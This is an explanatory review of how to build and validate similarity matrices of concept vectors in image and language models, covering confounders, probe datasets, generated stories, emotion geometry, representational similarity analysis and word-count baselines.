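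Holding the diagnosis constant follows a recommendation in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026). To find the direction of a confounder, such as a ruler, the analyst should usually take both the positive and the negative images from one class. Otherwise, if rulers are more common in pictures of melanomas, the vector for "ruler" also contains features of melanoma. The same applies to clinical findings. This is harder in small datasets, which may contain few melanomas with regular vascular structures.

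Storås, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the clinical value of concept-based AI explanations in gastrointestinal disease detection*, dealt with a similar problem in endoscopy images. They wanted vectors for "polyp" and "instrument", but doctors often hold an instrument next to a polyp. They therefore balanced instruments between the positive and negative sets for "polyp", and polyps between the sets for "instrument". Across 20 pairs of sets, "polyp" always had a TCAV score of 1 for abnormal images and 0 for normal ones, while "instrument" had no significant influence. They expected this because all the abnormal test images contained polyps, while instruments appeared in both classes. The cosine between the two vectors would directly test the balancing, although it wouldn't reveal any third concept that the sets have in common.

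Using other concepts as negatives is also practical when there are many concepts. To explain image classifiers, *ConEx* (2026) computes each concept's vector as the difference in means between examples of that concept and examples of all the others. The vectors then depend on which concepts are in the list, as centred vectors do.

### Replacing the whole probe dataset

Analysts rarely make a matrix twice from separate collections of images. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations*, by Ramaswamy and colleagues, shows how much the matrix could change if they did. The researchers made vectors for 32 concepts in an 18-layer scene-recognition network, once from each of two labelled collections, ADE20k and Pascal. The concepts were common enough to learn, with an average AUROC of 0.92 for ADE20k and 0.88 for Pascal.

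The average cosine between the two vectors for the same concept was only about 0.08. "Ceiling" had a cosine of 0.27, the highest of the five concepts the paper lists. The two "rock" vectors were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of −0.02, although each worked reasonably well on its own collection (AUROCs of 0.93 and 0.83).

Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that differences between the collections are responsible. For example, dogs appear in 12% of the Pascal images but only 0.5% of the ADE20k images. The dogs' surroundings may also differ, which would mix different concepts into the dog vector. Because the vectors came from trained classifiers, differences in the background noise also matter. Estimation noise may have lowered the cosines further, particularly for rare concepts. The published numbers don't separate these causes.

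A matrix made from ADE20k and one made from Pascal could therefore both have high values on the diagonal even if their concept vectors differ. The off-diagonal entries might still agree, since "rock" could have the same neighbours in both, but analysts would have to make both matrices to know. If "rock" is close to "mountain" in only one of them, the similarity probably comes from the pictures in that dataset.

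Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using probe images similar to the network's training images, which reduces the risk that the network responds to the probe images in unusual ways. It doesn't remove associations that the two sets of images share, such as hedges appearing beside paths.

They also found that the concepts in an explanation are often harder to learn than the class they are meant to explain. One explanation of the class "bathroom" used "toilet", "shower", "countertop", "bathtub" and "screen door", all of which were harder to learn than "bathroom". They argue that an explanation should use only concepts that are easy to learn. The melanoma classifier seems to have the same problem. It detects melanoma well, but its activations contain only weak linear information about the clinical findings that are supposed to explain its decisions.

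### When the missing concept is ink

In another study of skin lesions, the vectors had the wrong labels because another model had chosen them. Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, examined OpenFlamingo, a family of models that answer questions about pictures. Their concepts were the 20,000 most common English words and some medical terms. A separate model that matches pictures with text scored how well each word fitted each picture, and a linear regression found the direction in OpenFlamingo's activations that best predicted those scores.

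The vectors that raised the predicted probability of cancer included "tattoo" and "Purpura/Petechiae", a medical term for small areas of bleeding under the skin. The pictures with the highest scores on both vectors showed blue or purple ink, which dermatologists often use to mark a lesion for biopsy. To test whether the ink affected the predictions, Janizek and colleagues added ink marks to generated pictures of skin. The marks raised the predicted probability of cancer in three of four settings, the same three in which they had expected an effect based on the vectors. Another vector, labelled "hair", responded more specifically to scalps.

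They found the wrong labels by looking at pictures, without a similarity matrix. A matrix might have given a first hint, because "tattoo" and "Purpura/Petechiae" have little to do with each other medically, so a high cosine between them would have been suspicious. But it would have revealed the cause only if it had also included a vector for ink. With 20,000 concepts there are about 200 million pairs, far too many to inspect as a heat map. The analyst would have to list the closest neighbours of each important vector and still look at the pictures.

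## Similarity matrices from language models

Researchers who study language models rarely have to search for examples of a concept, because another model can write them. They can therefore cover many more concepts than the image studies did, and they have more control over what the positive and negative examples have in common.

Scherbakov and colleagues made vectors for 1,036 pairs of opposites related to AI safety, such as "admitting error" and "hiding error". For each pair, a language model invented situations and characters, then wrote two stories from each situation, one for each side of the pair. The stories came in five languages and ten genres, including fables, letters and memos, and two models each wrote half of them. The two million stories cost about $500. The researchers computed difference-in-means vectors for Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 models with 8 to 9 billion parameters.

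The matched stories remove many of the accidental associations that distort vectors for images. If a story about hiding an error takes place in a hospital, so does its counterpart about admitting one, and the subtraction removes the setting. But anything that regularly accompanies the concept remains. The word "sorry" appeared in 39 of 200 English stories about admitting an error and in none about hiding one, so the vector for admitting error probably also represents apologies.

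### How the contrast defines the concept

The idea of using generated stories came from Sofroniew and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, who in 2026 studied 171 emotions in the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They subtracted the average over all 171 emotions from each emotion's mean, instead of pairing each emotion with an opposite.

Scherbakov and colleagues object that centring changes what the vectors represent. If most emotions on the list are unpleasant, a centred vector for "calm" mainly represents the difference between pleasant and unpleasant feelings, more than the difference between calm and anxious. Adding emotions to the list or removing them also changes every centred vector. Scherbakov and colleagues therefore define each concept by a named opposite. In 2025, Chen and colleagues similarly built "persona vectors" from prompts that elicit opposing character traits.

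Pairs make the matrix harder to read because the sign of an entry depends on which side of each pair the researchers listed first. For example, the vector for "warmth vs coldness" has a high positive cosine with "empathy vs indifference" and an equally large negative cosine with "indifference vs empathy". A summary of the whole matrix should use squared or absolute cosines, which don't depend on this order.

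### Stable vectors can still depend on who wrote the stories

Accuracy settles well before direction does. With 128 stories per side, the median AUROC is already 0.985 to 0.997, but the cosine between two vectors for the same concept is still only 0.91 to 0.93. Someone who stopped collecting stories when accuracy levelled off would get matrix entries noticeably closer to zero than they should be.

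Some directions need more stories than others to converge. In every model, the slowest 5% of pairs included "truthfulness vs lying", "loyalty vs betrayal" and "egoism vs altruism". The two sides of these pairs use similar words, which Scherbakov and colleagues found predicts slow convergence. A small pilot can identify such pairs, because those with the lowest accuracy at 8 stories tend to have the least stable directions later.

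With all 1,000 stories per side, two random halves give nearly the same vector. But random halves contain the same mix of languages, genres and authors. The cosines are lower when the two vectors come from different kinds of stories:

| Two vectors for the same concept | Median cosine |
|---|---|
| From random halves of the stories | 0.994–0.995 |
| From one language and from the other four | 0.947–0.959 |
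| From one genre and from the other nine | 0.914–0.920 |
| From one author model and from the other | 0.865–0.873 |

Noise can't explain the last row, since each author model wrote 500 stories per side, as many as each random half contains. The two author models must write about the same concept somewhat differently. This difference hardly shows in classification accuracy, since a vector made from one author's stories classified the other's with a median AUROC of at least 0.993.

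The way a story is presented also affects the vectors. One format used the bare story, and another presented it as an assistant's answer to a request that named both sides of the pair. The average cosine between vectors from the two formats was 0.90 to 0.92. Concepts such as verbosity and step-by-step reasoning changed most, and "comforting vs tormenting" hardly changed. The changes largely followed a few directions common to all concepts, so an analyst shouldn't mix formats in one matrix.

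These results are still much better than those for photographs, where Ramaswamy and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.08 between vectors for the same concept from two collections. The diagonal of a matrix from generated stories should nevertheless include a comparison between author models, which is easy to make and more informative than another random split.

### Neighbours among 1,036 concepts

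In Qwen3-8B, the vectors close to "warmth vs coldness" include "empathy vs indifference" (cosine 0.943), "emotional availability vs withdrawal" (0.887) and "care vs harm" (0.850). Its median cosine with all the other concepts is 0.163. Two directions drawn uniformly at random in the model's 4,096 dimensions would typically have a cosine of 0.016, so even an ordinary pair of concepts overlaps far more than chance would predict.

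Scherbakov and colleagues tested whether neighbours such as warmth and empathy are different vectors or two noisy estimates of the same one. They converted each cosine $c$ into a distance, $\sqrt{1-c^2}$. For each concept, they then divided the distance to its nearest neighbour by the distance expected between two estimates of the concept's own vector. The ratio was above 2.4 for every concept in all three models.

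The warmth and empathy vectors have a cosine of 0.943, which gives a distance of 0.33. Two estimates of the same vector from 1,000 stories per side typically have a cosine of about 0.997, or a distance of 0.07. Warmth and empathy are therefore between 4 and 5 times as far apart as two estimates of the same vector, so they are clearly distinct.

However, this test accounts only for the noise from sampling stories. Vectors for the same concept from two author models typically have a cosine of about 0.87, which gives a distance of 0.49, more than the distance between warmth and empathy. A stricter test would compare the "warmth" vector from one author model's stories with both the "warmth" and "empathy" vectors from the other's. If the two "warmth" vectors weren't reliably closer, the difference between the two labels would mostly reflect how one model writes.

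### A few directions behind most of the similarities

The large overlap between ordinary pairs comes mostly from a few directions that many concepts share. Scherbakov and colleagues stacked all 1,036 unit vectors for Qwen3-8B and found that six directions account for 64% of their total squared length. They also computed the participation ratio of this collection, which was 10.3. For unit vectors, its reciprocal is the mean squared cosine over the whole matrix, including the diagonal. The root-mean-square overlap is therefore

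$$\sqrt{1/10.3} \approx 0.31$$

which is about twenty times the value for random directions.

The strongest shared direction separates good from bad, a distinction psychologists call valence. It accounts for 23 to 25% of the total squared length in each model. The next two directions seem to represent order and authenticity. In Llama, the valence direction has a cosine of 0.90 with "earning trust vs breaking trust" and 0.87 with "collaboration vs sabotage". If these two vectors had nothing else in common, their cosine would be 0.90 × 0.87 = 0.78. If their remaining components pointed in opposite directions, it would still be 0.57.

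A cosine of 0.90 means that 81% of the squared length of "earning trust" lies along the valence direction, so a high score on this vector could mean little more than that a text describes something good, despite the vector's label. As with the melanoma classifier, adding a row to the matrix for the suspected common cause would help.

The researchers also computed a valence direction from texts unrelated to the stories, by subtracting the mean activation of one-star product reviews from that of five-star reviews. Its cosine with the average concept vector, which closely follows the strongest shared direction, was about 0.3. This is far more than chance, but too little to treat the two as the same. Goodness in stories about trust and betrayal apparently overlaps only partly with satisfaction with a product.

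The researchers also used an algorithm to group the vectors into families by their nearest neighbours. One family included "correct code" and "valid syntax" along with "conscientiousness" and "reliability". High cosines within a family are expected in Qwen, because the algorithm used Qwen's cosines to form the groups. But the same concepts had an average cosine of 0.62 with each other in Llama and Gemma, compared with about 0.07 for random sets of the same size. A vector for correct code may therefore also respond to descriptions of careful people.

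### Agreement between models

Similarity matrices can be compared between models even when the vectors themselves can't be compared directly. For each concept, Scherbakov and colleagues took the cosines between its vector and the 1,035 others, then correlated these values between models. The median rank correlation was 0.987. Correlations were lowest for technical concepts, such as "exact closed-form solution" at 0.868.

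They conclude that one of these three models can replace the others for broad questions about which concepts are neighbours. But all three models were given the same stories, which may partly explain the agreement. A simple classifier that only counted words distinguished the two sides of a pair with a median AUROC of 0.986, so two models that represented little more than vocabulary could produce similar matrices.

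One experiment suggests that the vectors reflect more than a few distinctive words. For ten pairs, the researchers replaced the 30 most distinctive words on each side with neutral nouns such as "thing" or "place" and recomputed the vectors. Eight of the ten new vectors had a cosine of 0.94 to 0.98 with the originals, while "universalism" fell to 0.91 and "utilitarian push" to 0.78. Replacing 60 other words hardly changed any of the vectors. However, thousands of less distinctive words could still together account for the difference between the two sides. A matrix of cosines between word counts would be a useful baseline, since any agreement between the models beyond it would have to come from something other than word counts.

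### Emotions and human ratings

*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) repeated the study by Sofroniew and colleagues with Gemma 2 27B, an open-weights model that had not been trained as an assistant. Claude Sonnet 4.5 again wrote the stories about the 171 emotions. Hollowell subtracted the average over all emotions, then removed the main directions along which activations varied in emotionally neutral dialogues, as Sofroniew and colleagues had done.

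The neighbours in the resulting matrix make sense. "Afraid" has a cosine similarity of 0.987 with "scared" and 0.983 with "frightened", and "joyful" has a cosine similarity of 0.977 with "happy". Near-synonyms are a useful positive control because their vectors should be almost the same. The vectors for "frightened" and "scared" are also hard to tell apart in use. Of the 20 passages that scored highest on "frightened" in a large collection of other texts, 19 were also in the top 20 for "scared", so "fear" would be a more accurate label for both vectors.

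Both studies sorted the emotions into ten families, and groups for joy, anger and fear appeared in both. The researchers chose the number ten, and the boundaries between families aren't firm. Hollowell ran the same algorithm from 50 random starting points and compared the resulting groupings. Their average similarity score was 0.69, where 1 means identical and about 0 means unrelated. Scherbakov and colleagues likewise found no gap in the cosines around "warmth" that would mark the edge of a group. The blocks in a heat map of such a matrix are better understood as dense regions than as separate categories.

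Principal component analysis finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In Claude, the first component accounted for about 27% of the variance between emotions and the second for about 14%. The first ordered the emotions roughly by valence and the second by arousal, the difference between excited and calm states. These are the two main dimensions in a well-known psychological model of emotion. In Gemma, the first two components accounted for 26.7% and 13.4% of the variance.

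The two studies compared the components with ratings of 45 emotion words that Russell and Mehrabian had collected from people in the 1970s. Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, did a similar comparison for two smaller models with a newer set of ratings. They looked at many layers and had each model write stories for both:

| Model | Stories per emotion | Correlation with valence ratings | Correlation with arousal ratings |
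|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1,200 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 1,200 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 9 | up to 0.83 | up to 0.41 |
| Apertus 8B | 9 | up to 0.76 | up to 0.45 |

The values in the bottom two rows are maxima over layers and stories, which makes them look somewhat better than a single result chosen in advance. Nine stories per emotion were enough to find a clear valence axis, even though vectors from eight stories are unstable. This is because a principal component draws on all 171 emotions, and therefore on more than 1,500 stories, so much of the noise in the individual vectors averages out. A clear valence axis therefore doesn't show that the individual entries of the matrix are reliable.

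The arousal axis is much less robust. With stories written by Apertus, its correlation with human ratings never exceeded 0.21 in either model. Stories written by Gemma roughly doubled the correlation in both models, so the choice of stories mattered more than the choice of model processing them. Van der Ben and colleagues suggest that Gemma's stories may contain more physical signs of excitement, but they didn't test this.

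The correlation between the second component and arousal also depends on the list of emotions. When Hollowell repeated the analysis with random sets of 27 emotions, the median correlation fell to 0.43. The correlation was also unstable in the earlier layers of Gemma 2 27B. For these reasons, Hollowell doesn't count the arousal axis as replicated, even though the correlation in the main analysis was almost the same as in Claude.

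*Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) compared axes for valence and arousal with ratings of 44,728 individual words. The correlation reached 0.71 for valence but only 0.23 for arousal. The paper's explanation is that arousal depends on the situation, which a single word doesn't supply.

### How much of the emotion matrix comes from the words

Hollowell also made the kind of baseline that the Feature Stories matrices lack. A language model first replaces each token with its embedding, a list of numbers that doesn't depend on the surrounding text. Averaging these embeddings over the stories gives a vector for each emotion without running any layer of the network.

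The resulting matrix was already very similar to the one from two thirds of the way through the network, with a similarity of 0.88 on a scale where 1 means identical up to scaling. "Afraid" and "scared" had a cosine of 0.960 at this stage. Valence correlated with human ratings at 0.48, but arousal correlated at only 0.18.

Many of the sensible neighbours in the matrix therefore reflect which words occur in the stories, and only the improvement over this baseline is evidence of what the layers compute. This makes arousal the more interesting axis, despite its instability, because most of it appears only later in the network.

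To test whether the matrix also describes texts that weren't written to order, Hollowell scored about 830,000 tokens from other documents on all 171 vectors and correlated the scores for each pair of emotions. These correlations closely matched the cosines, with a correlation of 0.91 between the two tables. This agreement was not guaranteed, because perpendicular vectors can have strongly correlated scores, as shown earlier. However, these were documents that had scored highest on some emotion, so the match might be weaker in ordinary text.

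### When two matrices disagree

Agreement between models also depends on technical choices. In *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, Jeong (2026) made vectors for 20 emotions and a neutral state in twelve models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. For five of the six model families, the rank correlations between matrices ranged from 0.74 to 0.92. The two Llama generations had the most similar matrices.

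The sixth family was an exception, because the matrix from the base version of Gemma 3 1B had a correlation of only about 0.20 with every other matrix. Nearly all activations in that model point in almost the same direction, with an anisotropy of 0.997 out of a maximum of 1. Jeong considers cosines unreliable in such a model and recommends reporting the anisotropy next to the matrix. Multiplying every entry by the same positive number, or adding the same number to every entry, doesn't help because neither changes the correlation.

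For those comparisons, the models read finished passages about each emotion. Jeong also took vectors from text the models were generating themselves. In that setting, changing details such as the number of samples, the token position and the layer reduced the agreement between two matrices from the same model to 0.02 or 0.03. Two published matrices may therefore show almost no agreement even when the models don't differ.

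Noise is a likely reason. One version of the method generated ten texts from each of five story templates per emotion, but always chose the most probable next word. This normally produces the same text each time a template is used, so there may have been only about five different texts per emotion. Jeong doesn't report self-similarities for these vectors, which would show how much agreement to expect.

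For the main comparison, Jeong used the layer in each model with the lowest average cosine between emotions, on the grounds that it separates them best. But the average over 21 centred vectors can never be lower than −1/20, and it equals −1/20 whenever the vectors are equally long. The criterion therefore favours layers where the vectors have similar lengths, even if "afraid" and "anxious" are nearly identical there. Self-similarity or accuracy on new passages would be a better criterion.

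### Several vectors with the same label

A matrix can also show whether vectors that share a label are similar to each other. Nguyen and colleagues labeled all four of their vectors for admitting a hint's influence "faithfulness". They used four kinds of hint, all pointing to a wrong answer: a Stanford professor's opinion, metadata in the prompt, a way to trick the grader, and an unethical insider tip. For each kind, the researchers compared the model's activations in answers that mentioned the hint with those in answers that didn't.

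They also made vectors from written templates, in which the reasoning either acknowledged or ignored the hint. The cosines for Gemma 3 models with 12 and 4 billion parameters were:

| Pair of hints | 12B, own answers | 12B, templates | 4B, own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professor and insider tip | 0.82 | 0.85 | −0.12 |
| Professor and metadata | 0.65 | 0.81 | −0.01 |
| Metadata and insider tip | 0.49 | 0.89 | 0.13 |
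| Professor and grader | −0.15 | 0.87 | 0.23 |
| Metadata and grader | −0.20 | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| Insider tip and grader | −0.13 | 0.91 | −0.84 |

If all four vectors represented faithfulness and little else, the cosines between them should be close to their self-similarities. In the larger model's own answers, three of the vectors have a good deal in common, but the grader vector is less similar to them. The label "faithfulness" therefore seems too broad for at least one of the four. There is no sign of a common direction in the smaller model or in Qwen-3.5 9B.

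But the vectors in the first and last columns come from different layers. The researchers chose a layer for each vector based on how well a classifier could detect mentions of the hint there. In the 12B model, the grader vector comes from layer 7 and the others from layers 12, 15 and 41. Nguyen and colleagues consider such vectors comparable because each layer adds its output to a running total that all layers share. Even so, a model may represent the same thing along different directions at different layers. They also note that, in the 12B model, the vectors that didn't fit the pattern came from very early layers.

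The template vectors all come from layer 24, where the grader vector is no different from the rest. The layer may be the problem, or the templates may acknowledge every kind of hint in similar words, which would make the vectors similar whatever the layer. Vectors from the model's own answers at layer 24 would help decide between these explanations.

Noise may account for some of the low cosines in the smaller models. In one case, only 41 answers mentioned the hint, and model answers to exam questions vary far more than matched stories do. Self-similarities would show whether the vectors were stable enough to compare. Noise is a poor explanation for the cosine of −0.84 between the grader and insider vectors, which Nguyen and colleagues leave unexplained. A few coordinates with very large variance could produce such a value. To check this, an analyst could randomly assign the labels "mentioned"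 and "not mentioned" and see how often equally large cosines appear.

A low cosine in the matrix also doesn't show that two vectors have different effects. Nguyen and colleagues made further vectors by adjusting a direction until the model became more likely to write a sentence acknowledging the hint. These were almost perpendicular to the vectors in the table, with cosines of at most 0.04 in absolute value, yet adding them to the activations changed the model's behaviour about as much as adding the vectors in the table did.

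Even if the four vectors were identical, that alone wouldn't justify labeling them all "faithfulness". The researchers counted an answer as faithful if it mentioned the hint, whether or not the hint had influenced the answer. "Mentions a hint" would therefore be a more accurate label, since "faithfulness" adds a claim about why the model mentions it.

### Opposites need not point in opposite directions

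In a collection of pairs, vectors for opposite concepts have a cosine near −1 by construction, so this is not evidence about the model.

The result changes if each side gets its own vector. Suppose an analyst subtracts the average over all stories from the mean for "warmth" and from the mean for "coldness". Both vectors then contain what the two kinds of story share, such as personal relationships. The vectors for opposite clinical findings in the melanoma study probably overlapped for a similar reason. The formula for their cosine also applies here, with half the difference between the two sides replacing the effect of regularity.

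Scherbakov and colleagues found that the shared part and the difference were nearly perpendicular in Qwen3-8B, and that in the middle layers the shared part was typically 0.95 times as long as the difference. With these values, the cosine between two opposites is about (0.95² − 0.5²)/(0.95² + 0.5²) = 0.57, so opposites would look like related concepts. Part of this similarity comes from the matched stories, which share situations and characters.

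Sparse autoencoders learn their directions without labels, so comparisons between those directions don't depend on an analyst's choice of negatives. In autoencoders for the small language model Gemma 2 2B, 20 pairs of features with opposite meanings had, on average, cosines close to those of random pairs. The features that pointed in the most nearly opposite directions had cosines of about −0.99, but their descriptions were usually unrelated.

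A feature in a sparse autoencoder can be active or inactive but never negative, so the autoencoder needs separate features for "happy" and "sad". These features don't have to point in opposite directions. By the same formula, their cosine is zero if the part they share is half as long as the difference between them. The features' descriptions are also labels, and some of them may be wrong.

The lack of a negative cosine between the vectors for opposite concepts is therefore weak evidence against their labels. A more informative test is whether the difference between the two vectors separates new examples of one concept from new examples of the other.

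## Checking the matrix against relations known from outside the model

Analysts often judge a similarity matrix by whether each concept's nearest neighbours make sense, but this test is easy to pass. If a matrix has 40 concepts and a reader would accept any of 8 others as a sensible neighbour of "field", three neighbours drawn at random would include at least one sensible one 51% of the time. The reader could probably think of a reason for the other two.

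*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the researchers had made many comparisons without correcting for their number. Several methods of interpreting neural networks also give plausible results for networks with random weights. The paper recommends repeating the analysis on such networks, or with shuffled labels. Twenty repetitions can be enough, because an original result that beats all of them has a p-value of 1/21, below 0.05.

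The check is stronger if the analyst writes down the expected relations before looking at the matrix, using a source that doesn't depend on the network, such as a dictionary, a taxonomy or human ratings. For example, the analyst might predict that "hedge" will be closer to "tree" than to "sidewalk", which could turn out to be wrong. Browsing a heat map without predictions is still a good way to find suspicious pairs, but the analyst should then test those pairs on new examples.

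### Correlating two matrices

*Representational similarity analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini, 2008) proposed a general method for such comparisons in brain research. The numbers from a brain scan don't correspond to the numbers from a computer model. But if both respond to the same inputs, each gives a table of how similar its responses are to one another, and the two tables are the same size. The method, known as RSA, correlates the tables entry by entry, using only one side of the diagonal because they are symmetric. One table can also come from a hypothesis. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) describes testing a model by comparing the distances it predicts with the measured ones.

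For example, an analyst might expect only two pairs to be similar, "dog" with "cat" and "car" with "bus". The expected matrix then has a 1 for these two pairs and a 0 for the other four. Suppose the measured cosines are 0.6 and 0.5 for the two expected pairs, and 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.0 for the rest. Both expected pairs have higher cosines than all the others, as predicted, but the rank correlation is only 0.83 because the expected matrix contains ties.

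To see how often a perfect match would happen by chance, the analyst shuffles the concept names in one matrix, which moves whole rows and columns, and recomputes the correlation. Four concepts can form two pairs in only three ways, so one shuffle in three gives the same match. The six entries are therefore much weaker evidence than six independent observations.

Writing down a competing expectation also helps. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) gave language models 1,050 prompts that illustrated seven relations, such as "antonym" and "synonym". The prompts came in three formats: open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple choice. One expected matrix marked pairs of prompts with the same relation, and another marked pairs with the same type of question.

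Researchers made a vector for each prompt from a few attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between tokens. For the heads with the most effect on the answers, the vectors grouped mainly by question type, with an average cosine of 0.90 within a type in Llama 3.1 70B. A vector named "antonym" could therefore mostly represent "multiple choice". Vectors from other heads matched the relations better, but the researchers had chosen those heads because they did, so the match is not independent evidence.

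A high correlation can also come from the choice of inputs. In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) simulated two systems that transform their inputs with very different formulas. The systems' matrices were highly correlated for one set of inputs, labelled birds and bicycles, because the two formulas happened to rank the distances in that set similarly. For another set, labelled dogs and airplanes, the correlation was low.

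A low correlation can also be misleading, because a network may contain the expected information even if its matrix doesn't match the known relations. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) shows that if the inputs have symmetries, a network can represent them in several ways that work equally well but have different similarity matrices.

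### Mathematical definitions as a standard

In most subjects, the expected relations between concepts are partly a matter of opinion, but mathematical definitions are exact. Gangloff therefore used these definitions in November 2026 to check the vectors for 201 mathematical concepts. The vectors had only weak effects when he used them for steering.

The concepts include 101 structures, such as "group", "metric space" and "square". Gangloff drew an inclusion graph with an arrow from one structure to another if every instance of the first is also an instance of the second, leaving out arrows that follow from others. Every square is a rectangle and every rectangle is a parallelogram, so arrows lead from "square" to "rectangle" to "parallelogram". "Rectangle" is the parent of "square", and both "rectangle" and "parallelogram" are its ancestors. The distance between two structures is the number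 of arrows on the shortest path between them, in either direction.

A language model wrote up to 90 short texts about each concept. It was told not to name the concept, but did so in 38% of them. Gangloff ran the texts through four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and made centred concept vectors from the activation at the last token of each text.

To compare structures A and B, he divided the average score of A's texts on B's vector by the average score of B's own texts on that vector. The ratio is 1 if both sets of texts score equally high, and 0 if A's texts score no higher than an average text.

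The ratio decreased with distance in the graph, as expected. It was 0.72 to 0.85 for a structure's parent and 0.52 to 0.59 for an ancestor two steps away. In R1-Qwen-7B, one of the smaller models, it was 0.42 for ancestors three steps away and 0.26 for those five steps away.

Gangloff also tested two predictions about inclusion. The first, containment, is that texts about a structure score higher on its ancestors than on unrelated structures, since a text about squares is also about rectangles. Comparing parents with unrelated structures gave an AUROC of 0.90 or 0.91 in every model, but this could reflect the fact that parents are closer in the graph. To control for this, he compared ancestors only with unrelated structures at the same distance, which had to be at least three steps.

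The second prediction concerns direction. Texts about squares should score higher on "rectangle" than texts about rectangles score on "square". Gangloff measured the share of ancestor pairs for which this was true. These are the results at layer 16, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| | Direction | Containment |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.56 (0.47–0.65) | 0.55 (0.43–0.66) |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 0.57 (0.48–0.66) | 0.50 (0.38–0.63) |
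| R1-Llama-8B | 0.57 (0.49–0.65) | 0.51 (0.39–0.64) |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.54 (0.45–0.62) | 0.52 (0.41–0.64) |
| Word statistics | 0.47 (0.38–0.58) | 0.50 (0.39–0.62) |

Every interval includes 0.5, the value expected from guessing, but the intervals are wide enough that a modest effect is possible. In R1-Qwen-7B, for example, the average ratio at four steps was 0.34 for ancestors and 0.22 for unrelated structures. The direction results are slightly above 0.5 in all four models, but the models were given the same texts, so these aren't four independent confirmations.

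### Inclusion and the symmetry of cosines

Because cosine similarity is symmetric, a matrix of cosines can't show which of two concepts includes the other. Gangloff's ratio can change when the two concepts are swapped because it also depends on the lengths of the vectors.

For structures $c$ and $c'$, the ratio is approximately

$$r(c \to c') \approx \frac{v_c \cdot v_{c'}}{\|v_{c'}\|^2}$$

Suppose the vector for "rectangle" is (1, 0) and the vector for "square" is (1, 1), where the second entry represents equal sides. The ratio is 1 from "square" to "rectangle" and 0.5 from "rectangle" to "square". The numerator is the same both ways, so for vectors with a positive cosine, the direction test only checks whether the more general structure has the shorter vector. It would have the shorter vector if each extra requirement in a definition added a perpendicular part to the vector, as in the example.

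Park et al. found a similar pattern for categories of words, using their own estimator and measure of angle. The pattern doesn't hold for Gangloff's vectors, because the ratio from a structure to its parent would be 1 if it did. When he used Park et al.'s estimator, the vectors for a structure and its parent were nearly perpendicular, like those for unrelated structures. These results are evidence against one simple way of encoding inclusion, but the vectors could still encode it in a way that doesn't affect their lengths.

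Gangloff also tested whether vectors combine the way definitions do. If requiring inverses always changed a vector in the same way, the difference between "group" and "monoid" would point in the same direction as the difference between "ring" and "semiring". The average cosine between differences involving the same requirement was only 0.03 to 0.06, compared with 0.005 to 0.014 for differences involving separate requirements.

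### The same matrix from word counts

Gangloff repeated the analysis without a network. For each text, he counted the words and pairs of consecutive words, gave more weight to those that occur in few other texts, and compressed the result to 512 numbers. He then made concept vectors from these numbers in the usual way.

The word-count vectors distinguished a concept's texts from all the others with an average AUROC of 0.98, while the vectors from the models' activations reached only 0.72 to 0.79 across most layers. Word counts also reproduced the decrease in similarity with distance. When Gangloff removed the part of the models' ratios that word counts could predict, the remainder no longer decreased with distance.

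A matrix can therefore agree with relations from outside the model and still reflect only similarities between the texts. Texts about related structures share enough vocabulary to produce the distance effect, so the effect alone does not show that the network learned how mathematical definitions are related.

The comparison of AUROCs somewhat favors the word counts, because they cover the whole text while the activations come from a single token. Averaging the activations over all tokens raised the models' AUROC to 0.95–0.97. Much of this gain comes from vocabulary, since averaging the input embeddings, before any layer has processed them, already gave 0.90–0.91. But among texts with similar word-count scores, the averaged activations still distinguished concepts with an AUROC of 0.76–0.80, so they contain information that the word counts don't. The inclusion tests used only the last token,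 so a matrix made from averaged activations might show a distance effect that word counts can't fully explain.

A similarity matrix can resemble one built from word counts and still describe the network correctly, because the network may have learned its geometry from such statistics. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) attributes the arrangement of broader and narrower concepts in language models to how often words appear near each other. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) likewise finds that word co-occurrence predicts geometric patterns in transformers, the usual type of language model. Removing the part of the matrix that word counts predict could therefore remove some of what the network has learned.

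Word counts sometimes do worse than activations. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) trained a word-count classifier on artificially generated texts, and it performed significantly worse on the evaluation datasets than a classifier trained on activations. Analysts could test concept vectors similarly, by making them from generated texts and using them to score texts from another source. If the vectors beat word counts on those texts, that would be better evidence that they contain more than vocabulary.

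### Being about a concept and being an instance of it

Gangloff also tested whether the vectors represent membership, meaning whether an object is an instance of a structure. In an abelian group, the order in which elements are combined doesn't matter. The integers under addition are an abelian group, but $S_3$, the group of the six ways to rearrange three objects, is not. Yet texts about $S_3$ scored higher on the "abelian group" vector than texts about the integers.

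This is probably because $S_3$ is the standard first example of a group where the order of multiplication matters, so texts about it often discuss that order. The vector seems to measure whether a text is about the topic, so "about abelian groups" would be a better label. Negation also made little difference to the scores. "The integers are not a field" scored about the same on "field" as "the integers are a field".

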